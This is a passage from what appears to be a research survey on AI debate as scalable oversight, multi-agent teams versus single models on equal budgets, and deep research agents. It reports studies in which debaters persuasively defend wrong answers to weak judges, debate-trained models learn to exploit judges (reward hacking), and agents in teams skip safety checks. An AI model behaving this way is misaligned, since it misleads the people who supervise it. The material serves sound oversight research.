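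*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used experienced human debaters and also tried GPT-4 in their place. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, and a model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. The table shows the judges' accuracy, in percent, on two-option questions.

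| Study | Judge | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84 | 74 | – |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 78 | 80 | – |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4-Turbo | 76 | 54 | 48 |

The gains in the last two rows did not come from giving judges more text. Khan and colleagues limited both debates and consultancies to 900 words, and in Michael and colleagues' human sessions, debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

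GPT-4 may have gained nothing from debate in the earlier study because it argued badly. It presented about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters did, and 35 percent of the text it quoted was repeated. It was also less convincing than humans when defending a wrong answer. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60 percent when a human consultant did. When the GPT-4 consultant defended the right answer, judges were right 74 percent of the time.

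Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In a debate, both sides became more persuasive, and the side with the right answer gained more.

These results come from models that developers have long since replaced, and they don't show how much the arguments contributed. According to a later study by another group, verified quotations alone seem to have helped judges in Khan and colleagues' data more than quotations and arguments together. The judge started close to chance, so almost any relevant passage was useful, and a debate provides passages for both answers. A language model judge that could read the story did better still, scoring 92.5 percent.

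### When the judge can see everything

That later study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), covered nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the relevant text. In the other six, which included maths, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

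Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but this is a low bar when the consultant is wrong half the time. Compared with a judge who answered directly, debate helped on the hidden-text tasks for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When the judge could see everything, the results on the text-only tasks were mixed:

- **Gemma 7B** did better without the debate.
- **GPT-3.5** did better with it (p = 0.037), though this would not survive a Holm correction across the four judges.
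- **Gemini 1.0 Pro** showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- **Gemini 1.5 Pro**, the same model as the debaters, did worse with the debate.

When debaters quote a text the judge cannot see, they give the judge facts it did not have. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate can add only reasoning, and the judge has to be able to tell sound arguments from bad ones. A judge that can do this may already be able to answer the question without a debate.

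Kenton and colleagues also tested debate when the stronger model argues for the answer it chose, as it would in ordinary use. On the text-only tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84 percent of the time. When the model was the only adviser, a setup called open consultancy, judges mostly accepted its answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

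This is the same trade-off as between recovery and corruption. If 84 of every 100 answers are right and the judge rejects 10 percent of those after hearing the opponent, it loses 8.4 right answers. It must then catch more than half of the 16 wrong ones to do better than accepting everything. Fabien Roger, who proposed open consultancy, replied in the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the method was meant to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes.

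### Newer models and a single critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a related procedure with no hidden information. One model proposes a solution and argues for it, a second copy of the model acts as a critic that may agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. No model has to defend an answer it rejects. In the baseline, the consultant also argues for its own solution. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

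The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, which averages separate scores for recognising right and wrong solutions. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
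|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points.

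Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full exchange in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Cutting the debate from three turns to one had also made no significant difference in Kenton and colleagues' tests. A developer judging a finished answer could therefore start with one critique and skip the debate.

It is less clear whether the critic beats other uses of the same computation. Elasky and colleagues report that adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate on code. But for the larger Qwen pair, they give only a difference of 2.1 points (p = 0.24) in the main text and do not say which two conditions it compares. If the second consultant added 2.1 points, debate keeps most of its lead, but if debate still leads two consultants by 2.1 points, most of its advantage came from extra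 computation. They did not run this control on the puzzles, where the gains were largest.

Debate may help human judges more reliably than model judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had firm views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after they read an AI debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultancy. Among people sceptical of the scientific consensus, debate's 4.7-point advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference between people and models.

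These experiments all prompted finished models, but the original proposal was to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned from a model judge's verdicts. Reward hacking means learning to win the judge's approval without giving better answers. With a deliberately weakened judge, accuracy was highest when the first debater could answer the second one's criticism, and lowest when there was no critic. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than in a single judgement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also cites work in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, even though the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

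### How judges go wrong

Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts from their human sessions, about two dozen for each procedure, and often found more than one cause. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. In 38 percent, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25 percent, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. After consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest adviser, which happened in 52 percent of the wrong verdicts.

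Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, 12 on formal logic and 12 on common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw. Better debaters would not fix this kind of mistake. In six of the debates on misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest side interpreted it in its own favour.

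Some errors have little to do with the arguments:

- **Length.** Model judges tend to favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues set strict word limits to prevent this.
- **Order.** Kenton and colleagues found that model judges' bias towards an answer's position was stronger in debates than in their other procedures. They recommend randomising the order, since judging every debate in both orders did not significantly improve accuracy. Taking turns can also help the side that speaks last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found a significant advantage for the second speaker, although Kenton and colleagues did not.
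- **Confidence.** People who judged Michael and colleagues' human debates were right only 88 percent of the time when they reported at least 95 percent confidence. Rhetoric or a debater's manner also influenced some of the wrong verdicts.

A false argument can also be more convincing than a true one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts a system of equations, whose solution a judge can check, with a choice between two immigration policies, where a misleading argument may win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, models persuaded judges more often when defending what they believed, but their arguments for positions they did not believe were rated higher in quality in direct comparisons. A judge that scores style and clarity could therefore reward the wrong side. The models in the 2024 experiments had also been trained to be honest, so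 they may have been weaker liars than models trained to win.

### A judge stronger than the debaters

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) used a judge, GPT-5-mini, that was much more capable than most of the debaters, whereas judges are usually weaker than the debaters. The debaters were peers who chose their own answers. The judge scored each argument on eight qualities, such as factual grounding and logical structure. An answer won if it had the highest average score in two consecutive rounds. If the debaters all agreed after the first round, the program accepted their answer without calling the judge.

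On 100 MMLU questions, Phi-4-mini scored 55.0 percent alone. Three copies scored 60.4 percent when the debate ended as soon as a majority agreed, and 67.2 percent with GPT-5-mini as judge. But GPT-5-mini scored 90.8 percent alone, using 550 tokens per question, compared with 1,309 for the judged debates. As judge, it could choose only among the debaters' answers, and only when they disagreed. On questions about legal contracts, three copies of GPT-5-mini with a GPT-5-mini judge scored 80.2 percent, and one copy alone scored 83.4 percent.

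Bilgin and colleagues also proposed a rule for ending a debate without a judge. If pᵢ is the share of debaters who support answer i, their stance entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy (H) is zero when everyone agrees and highest when support is spread evenly over all the options. The debate stops when H falls below H_max(1 − e^(−0.14n)), where n is the number of debaters and H_max is the highest possible entropy. With four options and three debaters, the threshold is about 0.69, so a two-to-one split (0.92) leads to another round. With seven debaters, it is about 1.25, so a five-to-two split (0.86) ends the debate.

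With seven copies of Phi-4-mini on MMLU-Pro, this rule scored 45.0 percent and used 3,150 tokens per question, while stopping at the first majority scored 43.2 percent and used 4,801. The difference in accuracy is within the normal variation between runs, so the clearer benefit is lower token use. The experiment did not compare the rule with a vote over independent answers that used the same number of tokens.

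### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that the argument contains an error, but neither can find it with reasonable effort.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two debaters, Alice and Bob, in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If one of these claims is false and Bob has to guess which, he has a one in ten chance of being right. Even if he is right, Alice can split that range again, so she will almost always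 win with a false claim.

Their remedy gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is small enough for a human to judge.

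Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the other. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. With one false subclaim among ten, he can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an expected gain of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

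Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can stop a dishonest prover from gaining from its dishonesty, using computation comparable to the prover's. The bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a step, so each step of an argument has to split into only a few subclaims.

An honest prover can also win, but only under the further assumptions that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. A claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two-thirds of them do. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right has ρ = 10, so a 1 percent doubt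 about each step can add up to a 10 percent doubt about the conclusion.

The procedure rejects a correct argument that is not stable enough, because it can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated false one. Stability also affects how strongly the procedure rewards honesty. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument can be split. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, which could be a weak training signal.

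The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability. The result is purely mathematical and comes with no test on language models. It assumes that training finds the best strategies and that the human judges the final small claim correctly.

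## One model or a team on the same budget

In a vote or a debate, every model works on the whole question. A team can also divide the work, with one model planning, others each doing a part, and another combining the results. Each model then gets only a share of the budget and has to rely on what the others write.

### One model against five kinds of team

In their equal-token study, Tran and Kiela gave one model and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, from 100 to 10,000 per question. They used Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES, the set that includes the costume question, and from MuSiQue, where each question linked four facts. The models had no search tool and answered from memory. The teams were:

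- **Planner pipeline:** a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Parallel subtasks:** workers handle separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the whole question.
- **Debate:** two models answer and then criticise each other's answers, and an aggregator picks one.
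- **Ensemble:** several workers answer separately, and a model judge picks the best answer.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and two tests.

| Design | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| Planner pipeline | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
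| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 42.0 |

A single model working alone had the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up. At 10,000 tokens, three of the teams came within a point of it, but they used far more of their budget. The two open models averaged between 724 and 1,462 thinking tokens when working alone, while debates used 2,496 to 4,465 and ensembles 3,163 to 6,230. The study did not include a majority vote, which would have been a natural use for the single model's unused tokens.

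The planner pipeline's deficit is unlikely to be chance. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions at 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone answered 124 that the pipeline got wrong, and the pipeline answered 72 that the single model got wrong. By McNemar's test, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. The pipeline's reasoning named about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single model's. This sometimes turned up the right answer, but in 23 of the 124 questions, the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning and not in its final reply. Dividing the work can't supply a fact that the model never learned. On the 714 questions that both designs got wrong, the right answer appeared in their reasoning less than 4 percent of the time.

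Debate did better with the strongest model on the harder test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on MuSiQue with debate than alone at every budget, including 47.0 percent versus 41.9 percent at 5,000 tokens. But by the API's count, the debate used about three times as many tokens. When prompted to consider several interpretations before answering, the single model reached 45.5 percent. The debate may also have been a weak version, because the critique template that Tran and Kiela print contains the opponent's final answer but neither the question nor the opponent's reasoning.

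The budgets for Gemini are less reliable than those for the open models, because Google's API treats a thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. With a budget of 100 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 84 tokens and scored 36.8 percent alone, but used 281 tokens and scored 65.4 percent as a pipeline. The two Gemini models account for more than four-fifths of the pipeline's average lead at this budget, so the lead is weak evidence about how to divide a very small budget.

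The API's token counts are also hard to interpret at large budgets. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the API reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, working alone on MuSiQue, used an average of 1,687 thinking tokens. But it returned only about 359 tokens of reasoning, nearly the same as with a 1,000-token budget. The API may count reasoning that it does not return. Tran and Kiela could not establish how much computation Gemini used, so they matched the budgets they requested.

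### What a message can lose

Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A message made from the full context can't hold more information about the answer than the context does. If Y is the right answer, C the full context and M a message written from it, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose that a worker on the costume question finds that DiCaprio won at the ceremony of February 2016 for a film from 2015, and passes on only "2016". The next worker can't tell whether this is the year of the ceremony or of the film. A single model still has both dates in its context. It could also write the same message to itself and ignore everything else, so the best possible use of the context is at least as accurate as the best possible use of the message.

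However, real models do not make the best possible use of a long context. The theorem also covers only information, not the computation needed to extract an answer from it. The wording of a maths problem may completely determine the answer, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computation. The theorem also applies only to messages made from the same context. A worker that runs a search, or that is a different model, can add facts the single model lacked.

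To test what happens when a model uses its context badly, Tran and Kiela replaced some of Qwen3-30B's reasoning with random tokens before it wrote an answer. They left the question intact. The table shows the resulting accuracy on MuSiQue, in percent.

| Share of reasoning replaced | One model | Planner pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% | 20.0 | 22.5 |

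The single model lost six points, while the pipeline lost almost none. One likely reason is that the procedure damaged the reasoning within each call but not the short outputs that workers passed on, so each worker started with undamaged text. The pipeline also overtook the single model by about one point when a mask symbol replaced 70 percent of the reasoning.

These kinds of damage are artificial. In the more realistic test, which inserted up to 30 irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single model stayed ahead by more than two points. It also stayed ahead after the researchers deleted 70 percent of its reasoning. The experiment shows that a pipeline can be more robust in principle, but not that ordinary long contexts are bad enough to make it the better choice.

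### Whether the budgets were too small

A larger token allowance would probably have changed little on the equal-token study's questions, because the single models stopped well short of the limit. This weakens the objection that a few thousand tokens are too few to test a team. Tran and Kiela also ran five versions of Gemini with no limit. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1 percent alone and 48.9 percent as a pipeline. The difference was also less than half a point in three of the other four versions. Removing the limit closed most of the gap but did not put the pipeline ahead.

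The objection is stronger for work that takes hours or days. An extreme case is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer checked it, so its correctness does not depend on how the agents were organised.

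The result still can't show how much the agents gained from working as a team. Giving a single agent the same computation is hardly possible, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of work in sequence. A more practical control would be 10,000 agents that never exchange results. This control matters especially in mathematics, where a proof checker can recognise one correct proof among thousands of failures. Separate attempts are therefore more useful than they are in a vote, where the right answer also has to be common.

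### Tasks that divide well

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with teams on longer tasks that required tools, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without a vote. In others, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, the agents discussed it as peers, or the team combined both methods. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change from that rate for two of the team designs.

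| Task | One agent | Separate agents | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Code repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulation and operations. Anthropic's multi-agent research system similarly splits questions among agents that search in parallel. Peer discussion gave smaller gains on web research (9 percent) and office tasks (6 percent).

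In the crafting game, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Across all tasks and team designs, the average change from using a team was −0.3 percent.

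The budgets in this comparison were only roughly equal. The researchers matched the maximum number of iterations but report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent. The extra computation may explain part of the teams' gain on financial analysis, but it can't explain their losses on other tasks. The results for code repair and terminal commands are also uncertain because each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks.

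The rule that teams stop helping once a single agent exceeds 45 percent accuracy looks imprecise. The threshold is the ratio of two fitted coefficients, and one of them, 0.040, is not distinguishable from zero (95 percent interval −0.074 to 0.155). Peer discussion still improved results on office tasks, where single-agent accuracy was well above the threshold. Adding an orchestrator made results worse on terminal commands, where it was below.

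The study's full statistical model correctly predicted the best design in 87 percent of cases left out of the fitting, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it, so its success rate could be lower on a new kind of task.

The study also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures rather than how often the teams failed. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of one agent.

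### Mixture-of-agents

The best recent evidence for teams on short questions comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested mixture-of-agents, in which several model instances, called proposers, first answer separately. In each later layer, the proposers receive all the answers from the previous layer and write improved ones. A single aggregator then writes the final answer. The proposers' prompts stay shorter than debaters' prompts because they don't include a growing record of earlier rounds. In the main tests, the proposers were all copies of one model.

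The researchers estimated computing time from the number of calculations and the time needed to move the model's weights in memory. They then looked for the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method beats on both accuracy and cost. With Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the best results within about 20 times the cost of one answer were:

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
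|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Majority voting stopped improving after about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving. Mixture-of-agents worked best with one more proposer than layers. A smaller version with three proposers and two layers reached 70.1 percent with four calls, compared with 16 calls for the largest. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend majority voting when the budget is at most three times that of one answer.

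The lead over voting is only 27 questions out of 1,000. Each score has a 95 percent interval of about three points either way, and the researchers report no paired test. They also picked each method's best setting after seeing the results. They argue that the pattern is convincing because it recurs across similar settings and on a second benchmark. None of the models they tested were reasoning models. In Tran and Kiela's tests of reasoning models, no team averaged higher than a single model except at the smallest budget.

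The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. With Llama 3.1 8B, every method scored below 53 percent, less than a single answer from the 70B model, even when the small model used more computation. Weak proposers also limited the team. A large aggregator with small proposers scored 52.9 percent, while a small aggregator with large proposers scored 69.6 percent. Adding two small proposers to a team with three large ones lowered its score to 67.5 percent.

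### How teams fail

Some failures can occur only when agents pass work to each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy that sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. The first is poor system design, such as agents that repeat steps or lose the conversation history. The second is misalignment between agents, such as when one withholds information or ignores another's input. The third is faulty verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result. In the first version of the study, these groups made up 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 percent of failures, respectively, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

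The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* includes more than 1,600 labelled records from seven systems. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) used these records to estimate how often a handoff goes wrong. In ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company, a typical run had 14 handoffs, and 62.1 percent of runs contained some misalignment between agents. If handoffs fail independently, as in the earlier calculation for unchecked steps, about 7 percent of them go wrong. This estimate is rough because the labels cover whole runs and failures may not be independent. The runs also used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

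Newer systems still have some of the same problems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model. In the failed runs, agents most often ignored the advice they received or wrongly approved a result. The paper also notes that several kinds of failure require communication, so an agent working alone can't have them. Showing that a team fails more often than a single agent therefore requires comparing their success rates, not just listing the team's failures.

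Agents may also check less when they share a task. Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams could behave less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks, and attributed much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Making one agent responsible for safety helped, as did having a coordinator issue a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. These tests concerned safety, but ordinary errors could also get through when no agent is responsible for checking.

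### Debating only the uncertain questions

A team uses fewer tokens if it debates only the questions that seem to need it. In a 2026 system by Niu and Zhang, three different models first answer separately, and they debate only if they disagree. They debated 10.5 percent of questions on GSM8K and 83 percent on the hardest competition maths problems. This reduced average token use by about 10 percent on the competition problems, from 25,725 to 23,070, and by about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro.

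Agreement was a good sign that debate was unnecessary. When the models agreed and skipped debate, their answers were right 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was also a better guide than the models' stated confidence. When the researchers used stated confidence to decide which questions to debate, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 65.5 to 51.5 percent.

The threshold for skipping the debate needs checking before anyone copies this setup. Niu and Zhang say that two agreeing models were enough to skip the debate, but they set the threshold at 0.67, slightly above two-thirds. Software that applied this number exactly would skip the debate only when the answers were unanimous.

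Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, save more by starting with a single agent. If the probabilities of the tokens in its answer suggest low confidence, the agent consults other agents one at a time and stops once it is confident. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 maths problems, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
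|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote over seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate on every problem | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Selective consultation | 87.2% | 1,100 |

Selective consultation was about as accurate as the vote and used roughly a fifth of the tokens. The experiment had no control in which the agent tried again by itself when its confidence was low, so the saving may come from choosing when to use more tokens and not from the consultation. With GPT-4.1-mini, selective consultation scored only 1.2 points higher than a single answer on the same test.

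Low confidence did predict errors. Answers with confidence of at least 0.99 were right 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for those below 0.50. But Yoa and colleagues' proof that selective debate helps also assumes that another agent will often have the right answer and that the first agent will then improve. Their calibration test checks neither assumption.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* compared a majority vote with a debate on the same 300 MuSiQue questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question three times, and the table groups the questions by how far the three answers agreed. The counts of right votes are calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

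| Three answers | Questions | Vote was right | Debate fixed | Debate broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

Debate produced a clear net gain only when all three answers differed. But it corrected almost the same share of the vote's wrong answers in every group (28, 25 and 26 percent). The gain came mainly because the vote had only 12 right answers for debate to overturn when all three differed. Disagreement therefore predicted that debate would do little harm, but not that it was more likely to find the right answer.

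With Llama, a rule that used debate only when all three answers differed scored 45.0 percent, compared with 43.7 for always debating and 40.3 for always voting. With Ministral, the same rule scored 50.7 percent, compared with 49.0 for always voting. Neither the gain over always debating with Llama nor the gain over always voting with Ministral was statistically significant. Perfectly choosing between voting and debate on each question would have scored 56.0 percent with Llama and 58.0 with Ministral.

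The rule missed 31 of the 47 questions that debate fixed for Llama, because at least two of the first three answers had agreed on a wrong answer. Asking Llama to criticise its own answer did not identify these cases either, because it changed its answer on all 127 questions where its first three answers had agreed, whether they were right or wrong. The wording of the prompt may have caused this.

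A developer can test whether debate is worth using on uncertain questions by running a sample through both a debate and a larger vote that uses the same number of tokens.

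## Running deep research and what searching adds

Unlike planning or debate without tools, a deep research agent can find facts that the model never learned. But it also reasons for longer and makes many more model calls than a model answering once, so better results from the agent don't prove that searching helped.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks a deep research agent for a history of the Academy Award for costume design and its controversies. The request doesn't say how long the report should be, or whether a surprising omission from the nominees counts as a controversy. Some agents can ask the user, but others can only guess. Participants in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) used DR Tulu, an open research agent that doesn't accept follow-up messages, so they had to write a complete new request each time they tried to improve an answer.

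Searching doesn't settle what the user meant. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) asked nine models underspecified questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. The models withheld a direct answer 27.7 percent of the time without a search tool and 22.0 percent of the time with one.

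The agent then splits the request into subquestions. Shi and colleagues describe three ways to do this. In a parallel plan, the agent writes all the subquestions at once, which is fast but works only if no subquestion depends on another's answer. In a sequential plan, it writes each one after processing the previous result. In a tree-shaped plan, it explores several branches and abandons the unpromising ones. For the costume history, the agent could research the award's origins and its rule changes in parallel, but it can't ask who objected to a particular win until it has found the dispute.

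The choice of search engine can matter as much as the choice of model. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave 600 short questions about scientific papers to the agent DR Tulu and varied only the search tool. With ten results per search, the agent answered 81.2 percent correctly using BM25, an older method that matches keywords, but only 63.0 and 49.3 percent using two newer tools built on language models. The agent wrote its queries as strings of keywords, which suited BM25. Adding a second ranking step can also help. In *CORE* (2026), one that also picked out the relevant snippets raised another agent's accuracy from 62.6 to 70.8 percent.

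An agent also needs a rule for which sources to prefer. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), human testers noticed that early versions of the system chose content farms, which write pages to rank highly in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic then added advice on source quality to the prompts.

After a search, the agent can open the pages or rely on the short snippets in the results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained, such as who runs a company. Given the same search results, seven model configurations varied widely in how often they answered without opening a page, from 2.6 to 76.0 percent of cases. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited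 a page it had opened. The questions in the two groups may have differed, but a more direct test found a similar pattern. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

The agent can't keep everything it reads, because its context window is limited. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory, since the software cuts off the context after 200,000 tokens. It hands the searching to subagents, which return condensed findings. Other systems summarise older text as they go. Context management made little difference for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. It scored 91.2 percent on a browsing test with context management and 90.4 percent with a million-token window and no context management, according to LLM Reference. A long context can still distract a model from its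 task. Walters and colleagues repeated the full question after each page a model opened, which fixed 41 of 157 failed attempts to find the outdated line in a fact sheet.

After each round, the agent decides whether to continue. A developer can leave this decision to the model, set a limit on tool calls, or tie the limit to the type of request. In its prompts, Anthropic suggests 1 agent with 3 to 10 calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than 10 subagents for complex research. Early versions of its system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query.

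Finally, the agent writes the report and adds citations. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent adds the citations by looking for the place in the sources that supports each claim. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) classified failures in about 1,000 reports. More than 39 percent of the failures arose when the agent wrote the report, often because it made up professional-sounding content, and more than 32 percent arose when it retrieved, combined and checked evidence.

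### Separating facts, reasoning and search rounds

A deep research agent may do better than a model that answers once because it has access to outside facts, because it reasons more, or because it searches repeatedly. Xie and colleagues' experiments come close to separating these explanations. They used 1,188 questions, half of them answerable, and let models search Wikipedia.

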